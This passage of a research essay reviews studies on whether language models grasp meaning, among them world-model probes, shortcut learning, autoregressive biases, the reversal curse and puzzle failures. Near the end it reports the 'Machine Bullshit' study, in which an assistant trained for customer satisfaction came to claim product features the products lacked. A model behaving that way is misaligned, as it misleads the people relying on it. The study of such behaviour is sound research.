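This is partly a small lookup table. Its 100 pairs of last digits, combined with an estimate of size, cover thousands of sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no plus sign, such as citations where adding the volume number to the year the journal began gives the volume's year. Memorising "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain why the feature was active there.

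When asked how it had got the answer, Claude produced the explanation people give for addition in writing, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The tracing found a different method. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method, whichever side of the argument it seems to support.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their approach gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had post-training, so the study can't show what text prediction alone produces.

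### Following the rules of invented languages

Zimmerman and colleagues tried to separate the possible senses of "pattern matching" using outputs alone. They invented languages in which following the instructions means writing text that would be very unlikely in English. They tested five models, counting Qwen3 twice because they ran it both with and without writing out its reasoning first. The others were GPT-4o, OLMo, and Llama 3. Each model answered each task 50 times, and most tasks came in three wordings.

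In one group of tasks, the models wrote a short story. The first prompt asked for an ordinary story. The second listed dozens of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as QJ and ZX, but asked for a story in English. The third gave the same list and asked for a story in a language whose words are built from those pairs. If models simply repeat what is in the prompt, the stories from the last two prompts should contain about the same number of rare pairs.

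| Median share of letter pairs that were rare | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs listed, new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning (raw output) | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama 3 (raw output) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

For the first three rows, Zimmerman and colleagues removed text that wasn't part of the story. Just listing the pairs had a small effect on every model, but the instruction to use them had a much larger effect on all except Llama.

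In a second group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated to the main one, all five models chose pairs of verbs that were less alike. This goes against a strong pattern in ordinary text, where neighbouring verbs are usually related.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages, which required combining about 15 rules. The first language has no pronouns, puts the verb at the end of the sentence, and marks the past tense with "-qw". The second puts the verb in the middle, marks the past with "-jx" and the future with "-qw", and expresses "Mary's mother" as roughly "she-before-Mary". So "Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw", meaning that Mary spoke to her mother, should become "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary". All five models gave answers closer to the correct translation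 than random strings were, and Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly.

Another translation task required answers made mostly of digits and punctuation, with none of the characters from the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to the correct answer. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

To check whether the models could have seen these languages before, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, but they can't rule out exposure for models whose training data are secret. They acknowledge that a copying mistake left one of the story prompts with two wordings instead of three, and that the story prompts differ in more than the instruction. They claim only that some models sometimes follow such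 rules in a way that surface statistics don't explain, not that the models reason or understand as people do. When a model fails, they can't tell from its output whether it didn't grasp the rule or just couldn't write the answer.

The study is good evidence against stored answers and simple word associations. It is weaker evidence about pure language models, because Llama was the only one close to pure, and its stories with the new language weren't reliably different from those where it only saw the list. That may be because a model without post-training hasn't been trained to follow instructions. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) reports preliminary tests in which such models struggled to produce truly meaningless sentences. A little extra training seemed to bring out the ability to separate meaningfulness from grammar, even though the training data had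 no examples of people judging grammar. If so, models may learn abilities from text prediction that they can't show when prompted.

Reasoning in writing helped a great deal with the digits. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) explain that a model can use its own text to test steps and correct mistakes, and they cite a proof that this lets models of the usual design solve problems they can't solve in a single step. They think "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of earlier models but became outdated when models began to reason this way. But Othello-GPT, which wasn't trained to reason in writing, was already doing more than recombining stored sequences.

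### A street map with impossible streets

A language model can also get nearly everything right while its internal model of the world is badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They took the start and end points of taxi rides in New York, computed routes between them, and trained models on the turn-by-turn directions. The models gave directions that were almost always valid for trips they hadn't seen.

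Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the directions fitted any single map. If two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, the same onward directions should be possible after both. If they reach different corners, some directions should work after one but not the other. The models often broke these rules, treating one corner as several or several as one.

They also reconstructed the map that best fit the models' directions. It contained many streets that don't exist, including some with physically impossible orientations and some that would have to pass over the buildings and roads in between.

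None of this mattered on ordinary trips. A driver who knows the city can find another way after a detour, but when Vafa and colleagues forced a model trained on shortest routes to take one at about 1% of its turns, the share of successful trips fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

Probing would have missed much of the problem, since a probe could read the taxi's current location from the models' activations quite accurately. A probe can score well on individual facts even when the model's overall representation is inconsistent, which is a good reason to be cautious about the Othello probes too. In the same paper, though, the Othello model trained on random games passed the consistency tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly.

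### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits of planets around stars. It became extremely good at predicting where a planet would go next. These orbits all follow from Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. The researchers tested whether the model had learned anything like that law.

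To find out, they trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. A model that already represented the force should have needed few examples, but this one did poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got nonsensical laws that differed depending on the sample of solar systems.

The model may not need the force to predict orbits. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately without knowing the law of gravitation. But Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's laws don't cover. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that the model would do well on other problems that the same physics would solve, but not a reason to doubt its predictions of orbits.

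The paper also reports that models trained on Othello, when given some further training to reconstruct the board, often produced boards that were wrong but had the correct legal next moves. This suggests that the models retained the information they needed to predict moves and represented the rest of the board less accurately. The result is consistent with the intervention experiment, which measured only whether the predicted moves were right.

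Other researchers have found skills that consist of many narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models do arithmetic. They found many individual neurons that each raised the probability of certain answers under a simple condition, such as the result falling within a certain range, but no general procedure for adding. Each neuron was imprecise on its own, but together they accounted for most of the correct answers. The 2024 forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes something similar in Othello-GPT, where many neurons handle particular moves and arrangements of nearby discs.

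These findings are consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT. Many narrow rules can together produce a nearly perfect representation of the board, just as Claude's two rough routes combine to produce a correct sum. But unlike a general procedure, which either works everywhere or has a fault that shows up everywhere, a collection of narrow rules can fail in unexpected cases.

### Does an internal model amount to meaning?

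If Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, that would explain why it can handle games it has never seen. Bender and Koller could still say that it hasn't learned what the moves mean.

If people had played all the same games with coins, using heads for black and tails for white, the lists of moves would have been identical, and so would the trained model. As in the Twin Earth example, nothing in the model determines whether it represents discs or coins. The link to discs came from Li and colleagues, who matched the model's activations to a board with black and white discs.

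Software picked the moves in the 20 million random games, so there was also no communicative intent behind them. Yet the model trained on those games predicted legal moves far better than the one trained on the games of experts who were trying to win. Part of the reason is surely that it had many more games to learn from, but the lack of intent evidently didn't prevent it from learning the game.

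The robot programs are harder for Bender and Koller to dismiss, because a model that tracks where the robot ends up has some of what they count as a program's meaning. They could reply that the grids in the training data partly grounded the model, as unit tests would. Either way, the explanation of why the model writes correct programs stays the same.

### Where a partial model would fail

A model with an incomplete representation of its subject should perform well where its training data were dense and fail suddenly elsewhere. The taxi model performed this way, and its accuracy on ordinary trips did not indicate that it would fail after a detour.

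Kempt and Lavie attribute this sort of brittleness to a lack of grounding and common sense, but the taxi experiment suggests another cause. Vafa and colleagues trained one of their models on random routes through the city instead of the shortest ones, and it handled detours much better. Both models learned from the same kind of symbols and had the same amount of grounding, so a lack of meaning can't explain why one of them failed on detours so much more often. The random routes included turns that a sensible driver would never take, and those are the turns that matter after a detour.

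## Which failures follow from being trained to predict text?

If the taxi model is typical, people may be able to predict a model's mistakes from its training without settling whether it has meaning. Researchers were already doing this before 2020, and Bender and Koller cited two of their results.

### Taking the clue out of a test

One is the argument comprehension test on which BERT fell to chance. Niven and Kao (2019) studied this test in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions. The reason supports the claim under one assumption and counts against it under the other. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is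 that they all do.

BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. The score made Niven and Kao suspicious because the questions require knowledge nobody had given the model, such as how redirecting affects consumer choice.

They first looked for words that gave answers away. In 64% of the questions, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was the right one 61% of the time. They then trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without any claims or reasons. Nobody could answer such questions properly, yet BERT's best run got 71%. Finally, they added a copy of every question with the claim negated. For example, when "Google is not a harmful monopoly" becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the assumption that was wrong becomes right. With both versions included, every word appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best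 score fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), the source of the other result, on the overlap shortcut, first examined the data researchers used to train BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some training examples, the second sentence used only words from the first. It followed from the first in 2,158 of these and didn't in 261. A model that always answered "yes" to such pairs would be right about 89% of the time, so training would do little to correct this shortcut.

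To test whether models did this, they generated 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them, and fails on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, which had scored 84% on the ordinary test, was almost always right on the new pairs where the shortcut worked. It scored far below chance on the rest, and got 0% when the two sentences only swapped subject and object. Crowdworkers found the pairs hard too, but they scored about the same on both halves, at 75% and 77%.

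McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples of the same types to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and BERT did very well. When they left some types out of the additions, BERT handled some of the omitted types but still failed on others. So BERT could learn to do much better, but it hadn't needed to with the original data.

These results support the no-meaning argument less than they seem to. The argument covers models trained only on form, but BERT had also trained on thousands of questions with labelled answers before it took either test. It learned the shortcuts from those labelled questions rather than from its training on form alone.

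Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, later gave the overlap test and four similar ones to pure models, the untuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models did poorly on nearly all of them with no examples in the prompt, but a single solved example helped a great deal. Madaan and colleagues found almost none of the overlap test in the training data they checked. By contrast, *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3, after further training on the same labelled data as BERT, did no better on the overlap test than the much smaller RoBERTa. A large model can apparently learn a bad habit from a narrow dataset as easily as a small one.

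### Likely and unlikely answers

A dataset can be fixed, but the training objective affects everything a model learns. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to work out which mistakes models would make from that objective, autoregression, which here means predicting each word from those before it. They borrowed their method from biology, where an animal's abilities and flaws can be explained by how it evolved. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, and they do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds. People get back pain partly because our bodies evolved from ones built for walking on four legs.

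Language models are trained to predict internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected them to do better at common tasks than at equally difficult rare ones, and better when the right answer is likely text. They expected likely inputs to help too, but less. They predicted these effects even for tasks such as reversing a list, which have one right answer regardless of how likely the text is.

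The argument about likely answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose the end of a coded sentence decodes to "of their owl". To use invented numbers, a model that decodes imperfectly might give the coded word a probability of 0.9 if the original was "owl" and 0.1 if it was "own". If "own" is 100 times as common as "owl" in that position, the odds are 0.1 × 100 to 0.9 × 1, or about 11 to 1 in favour of "own". If the model decoded perfectly, the 0.1 would be 0, and it wouldn't matter how common "own" was. So the less certain a model is about the rule, the more it favours a common answer over the right one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave roughly as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

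They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. They used 100 sentences from a news site as likely answers. They made less likely answers by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length, and very unlikely ones by then shuffling the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

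| Task given to GPT-4 | Favourable condition | Unfavourable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (usual version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Encoding in rot-13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

GPT-4 also did much better with rot-13 than with a shift of 2, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer online. Its wrong answers were often in good English. Asked to decode a shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." A user who didn't check the cipher would have no reason to suspect the mistake. In a small trial, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had just got wrong,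 on a scale from 1 to 10, and it rated all of them 1.

They claim that some cases are *harder* for language models than others, and explicitly don't call any of them impossible. A better prompt that raises all the scores therefore doesn't refute the claim, but equal scores on likely and unlikely answers would. One weakness is that the scores will also be equal if the test is so easy that the model gets everything right. Another is that GPT-4 had post-training, which they left out of their analysis because text prediction takes up far more of the training.

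### What changes when the objective changes?

If training to predict text explains the errors, training on an additional objective should change them. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason in writing before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* and found that the additional training changed the errors only partly.

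o1's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But it did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. To check whether the tests had become too easy, McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. When sorting lists in which every word began with "i", o1 did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than a shift of 12 when the answers were unlikely. And o1 wrote far more reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, a difference in difficulty that accuracy alone didn't show.

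Other experiments also suggest that the training objective contributes to some failures. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small models to say whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s. When the strings were long and the data contained few worked demonstrations, models trained only to predict the next token failed on new strings. They improved rapidly with reinforcement learning afterwards. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever choice appeared most often in its prompt, a habit that suits text prediction, even when the reward was poor. The largest mostly avoided this, but it settled on an option too early.

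*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses the cipher to measure such preferences. It gives models random letters and asks which shift produced them. Every shift is equally plausible, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

It isn't clear how strongly the leading models of 2026 show the effect. It hardly matters for shift ciphers, since a model that can run code can write a short program to decode them. It matters more for tasks that a program can't do, such as accurately reporting a very unusual clause in a contract. A reader of such a report should check whether the model has substituted a more common clause.

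### New numbers and irrelevant facts

A model that has seen a school maths problem many times might do worse when someone changes the details. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested about 25 models.

Most models did a little worse on the new versions, but the best models' scores fell only slightly, by 0.3 points for GPT-4o. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by about 12 points for one Gemma 2 model. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation as a sign that models don't reason properly. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that much of it could be chance. If a model is right 80% of the time, its scores on sets of 100 independent questions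 will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 questions. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points. The sets shared templates, which should reduce the spread, but a gap of 12 points is still weak evidence that models don't reason properly.

The second experiment is more convincing. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. With such clauses, o1-preview's accuracy fell from 95% to 77% and GPT-4o's from 95% to 63%. The worst-affected model lost about 65 percentage points.

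This error is what one would expect from training on word problems, where nearly every number is there to be used. A cooperative reader might also make it, since people don't usually mention details like the size of kiwis without a reason. Schoolchildren make similar mistakes. We'd need people's scores on the same questions to know whether the error is specific to models, but it matters either way to anyone who gives a model messy real documents.

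The weakness lasted into 2025. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to maths problems, including the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. They reported that this made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, about three times as likely to answer wrongly, though its error rate was low to begin with. By 2026, new names and numbers in a school problem probably no longer caused trouble, given GPT-6 Astra's score on the research mathematics in FrontierMath. Irrelevant sentences may still have done so, since FrontierMath doesn't test for them.

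### Facts learned in one direction

Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a more direct consequence of the objective in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The model could then complete such statements in the order it had learned them, but not in reverse. In one set, where the description came before the name, it was right 97% of the time in the original order and about 0% of the time in the opposite order. When it had learned the name first and was then given the description, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

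This happens because training on a sentence that begins with Hawthorne's name raises the probability of *Abyssal Melodies* given "Uriah Hawthorne", but the training formula for that sentence has no term for the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" given *Abyssal Melodies*. A person who learns the connection in one direction normally knows it in the other, but the model has to be trained on each direction separately.

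Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This second test is less well controlled, because the web has many pages about Tom Cruise and few that start from his mother. People have some trouble of this kind too, such as when they try to say the alphabet backwards.

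The failure is also limited to facts learned in training. If the prompt states that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, models have no trouble naming the composer. So they can make the inference, but they can't retrieve the fact from training when the question reverses the order in which the training text stated it. If they generally couldn't grasp what "composer of" means, they would presumably have trouble in both cases.

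In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a text-only model, to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage instead of only predicting the next word, so it learns from the text after a gap as well as before it. Given lines from famous Chinese poems, GPT-4o produced the next line 83% of the time but the previous line only 34% of the time. LLaDA knew fewer poems, and produced about half of the next lines and somewhat more than 40% of the previous ones. Both models learned the poems from text, so it is hard to attribute GPT-4o's much larger gap to a lack of meaning.

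Most commercial models still predict text from left to right. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that a Gemini model still failed to reverse facts it had learned through further training. It did much better when they also trained it on inferences that a model had written out from those facts. For important facts, a developer can do the same or give the model a search engine.

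### Puzzles with a thousand moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple, received much more attention. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all.

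On easy puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this had happened by about ten discs. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they could have written more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much.

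Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution, and that models had lost marks for not solving them. He also said the longest answers wouldn't fit in the space allowed, and that models could easily write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and it contained mistakes, but his point about the river puzzle was correct.

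Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they tested only solvable river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of people. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give the moves in stages, so limited output length wasn't the whole explanation.

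Small errors account for much of the rest. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, independently, it will complete seven discs (127 moves) about 88% of the time, ten discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and twelve discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. The model's accuracy per move is the same throughout, even though the results look like a collapse. Text prediction makes the decline worse, because a model treats its earlier mistakes as part of the text it is continuing. McCoy and colleagues list this among the effects of training models to predict text.

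But the number of moves doesn't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that this is because the web contains few examples of river crossings with more than two pairs, which is the same explanation as for the rare ciphers.

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, reported a correct solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the puzzle into single moves, gave a small OpenAI model the strategy, and chose each move by a vote among the model's repeated answers. This made up for errors that would have accumulated in a single long answer, without needing a model that was more intelligent or whose words had more meaning.

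### Defining a concept without applying it

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues came closest to testing understanding itself in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Exams work on people because someone who can answer a few well-chosen questions about a concept usually understands it. They don't work on a model that can answer those questions and still misuse the concept in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

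"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to recognise, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

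The failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for the other two tasks, on a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means as many errors as guessing. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so a rate of 0.55 means that models got about 28% wrong, which is still bad given that they had just stated the right definition. People sometimes quoted the 0.55 as if models had got more than half the questions wrong.

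Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so the gap may not be unique to models. The training data may explain its size in models. Textbooks and websites define the ABAB rhyme scheme many times in similar words, but each new poem needs a combination of words that nobody has written before. If this explanation is right, the gap should be widest for concepts that many sources define but few illustrate, which could be tested by counting definitions and examples in the training data.

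Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge examples the models had written. GPT-4o was often inconsistent, scoring 0.64 on a similar scale, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to 0. This suggests that newer models are more consistent, but a model can be consistently wrong. All these models came out before 2026, so their scores don't show how often a current model misapplies a concept it can define.

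### Formal and functional competence

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues took a middle position in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, first released in 2023. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding.

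The distinction comes from neuroscience. The brain areas that process language are largely separate from those people use for arithmetic or logic. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do sums and play chess. Mahowald and colleagues therefore warn, as Mitchell does, against inferring good thinking from fluent language. They also warn against concluding from poor reasoning that a model knows little about language.

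They judged that models had developed very good formal competence, but that their functional competence was patchy and would often need special training or outside tools. This forecast of how developers would make progress has held up well. o1's gains came after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and many products now send calculations to a code interpreter. The experiment with strings of 1s also shows that special training can teach models something that text prediction alone doesn't.

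The distinction is too coarse to show which tasks will go wrong, so someone still has to test each kind of reasoning. Reasoning is a functional skill, yet GPT-3 learned to add two-digit numbers from text prediction alone. Decoding a shift cipher takes the same skill whether the letters are shifted by 13 places or 2, but GPT-4 did far better with 13.

### What does a lack of meaning add?

GPT-4 had no more access to the meaning of a sentence in one cipher than in the other, so the no-meaning argument would lead us to expect the same score for both. How often each cipher appears on the web predicts which score will be higher, though not by how much. Similarly, the training objective predicts that GPT-4 will have more trouble identifying Tom Cruise from his mother's name than naming his mother, while the no-meaning argument applies equally to both questions.

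*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) recommends dropping the demand for grounding altogether. It follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write, and held that frequency of use largely governs it. On this view, people should judge a model by whether it has mastered the relations between words in its texts. But if frequency explains why models do well, it should also explain why they do badly where examples are rare, so Borchmann's position gives reason to worry about different failures rather than fewer.

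The no-meaning argument has been useful because it gives researchers a reason to doubt high scores. Niven and Kao found the giveaway words because they doubted that BERT could evaluate arguments at nearly the human level, but it took the altered test to show that BERT was relying on those words.

The argument that language models lack meaning may also help predict how well they do on tasks that people learn through their bodies. McCoy and colleagues take no side on whether models have meaning, but they expect tasks that depend on it to be harder for systems trained only on text. They tested a cipher that replaces each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. Typists know the layout from using their fingers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly overall, but they got more letters right than the examples in the prompt could account for, so they had learned part of the layout from text. GPT-4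 improved when the prompt listed which letter replaces which, so missing knowledge was part of the problem. Both models still had the trouble they had with every other cipher. Even with the list, GPT-4 made many mistakes, and GPT-3.5 did worse than without it.

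## Does lack of meaning explain why models state falsehoods?

Language models sometimes invent court cases, birthdays and book titles, and state them as confidently as facts. People usually call these inventions hallucinations. One explanation is that models have learned words without encountering the things they stand for. *Does Writing have a Future?* quotes a 2023 *New York Magazine* profile of Bender that describes models as "great at mimicry and bad at facts" because they have "no access to real-world, embodied referents".

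If that is right, it is puzzling that models get so many facts right. Bender answered in her November 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, that when the output is correct, this is "just by chance". *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a report of the lecture in the student newspaper The Student Life, quotes her as adding that "you might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball", a toy that shows a random answer when shaken.

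### Right by chance

"By chance" could mean that correct answers are random, as with the toy, whose answers have nothing to do with the question. It could also mean that the system isn't aiming at truth, so a true answer is a side effect of something else it does. Only the first meaning lets us predict how many answers will be right.

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. A system that guesses will get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of √(198 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6, so it will hardly ever get more than 70 right. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its model GPT-5.2 Thinking got 92.4%, or about 183 questions, which is about 22 standard deviations above the average for guessing.

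That figure comes from the company itself, and the questions have been public since 2023, so some of the answers may have been in the training data. This could have inflated the score, but a model that recalls answers from its training data isn't guessing.

The word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" doesn't support the random sense either. A model picks its tokens at random, but its probabilities depend on the question, whereas the toy's are the same whatever anyone asks. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.92, it will pick that option 92% of the time.

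Bender probably didn't mean the random sense. In her slides, she argues that even a chatbot that was right 95% or 100% of the time would be a bad way to look for information, because its users wouldn't get to compare sources or refine their questions. That objection doesn't depend on how often a chatbot is wrong, but the comparison with the toy does, and it is badly misleading for current models.

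### Indifferent to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater developed the other sense in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They take the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true. A student bluffing through a seminar may say several true things, but doesn't have to keep track of the truth as a liar does to hide it.

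Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, then it doesn't intend to say anything true. If it does, they come from its design, and its designers built it to write text that seems human. They are less sure about the hard kind, because it depends on whether a program can have intentions.

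They also accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. People write more truths than chance would produce, so a good imitation of their writing will also contain many truths. The charge of bullshit is therefore about how ChatGPT produces its answers, and we can't use it to work out how many are wrong.

Fisher (2024) thinks the argument moves too quickly from having no intentions to being indifferent. The wind has no intentions, but when it makes a "shhh" in the trees it isn't bullshitting, because it isn't saying anything. Hicks and colleagues had considered the similar case of a rock, and answered that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. To avoid the problem, Fisher proposes a definition on which a system bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that language models can bullshit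 in this sense but don't have to, because developers can add checks.

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. It described laughing onlookers, photographers and Major's good-natured smile. In November it answered the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspects that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. Two replies can't establish that, since a model may answer the same prompt differently twice in one day. But under her definition, people can at least test for bullshitting and reduce it.

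Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to the word "indifferent". A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north because the two roughly line up. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the one that makes the sentence true.

A language model can be expected to state falsehoods where the likely continuation of a text isn't the true one. Stephanie Lin and colleagues tested this in *TruthfulQA* (2021), using 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they were better at imitating what people write, including the mistakes.

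Hicks and colleagues are right that training a model to predict text doesn't aim at truth. But how often the model says something true anyway depends on how often the likely text on a subject is also true.

### Training a model to please

Post-training can make a model's likely answers more or less accurate. When it uses human ratings, raters can mark down the falsehoods they notice, though they don't notice all of them. Several studies have found that such training reduces some kinds of false statement, such as conspiracy theories. *The Polite Liar* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues that this training makes models indifferent to truth by design, on the grounds that it rewards what satisfies people and gives no weight to whether an answer is true.

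In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of training a model for immediate satisfaction. Their assistant, based on Meta's small model Llama-3-8b, helped customers in a simulated shop. For example, a customer might want a phone with 5G. The assistant's product information showed that the cheapest phone had 5G, showed that it didn't, or left the question open.

| How often the assistant claimed the feature | Before training | After training |
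|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, they also asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features, and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its "internal belief". They then calculated a Bullshit Index,

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

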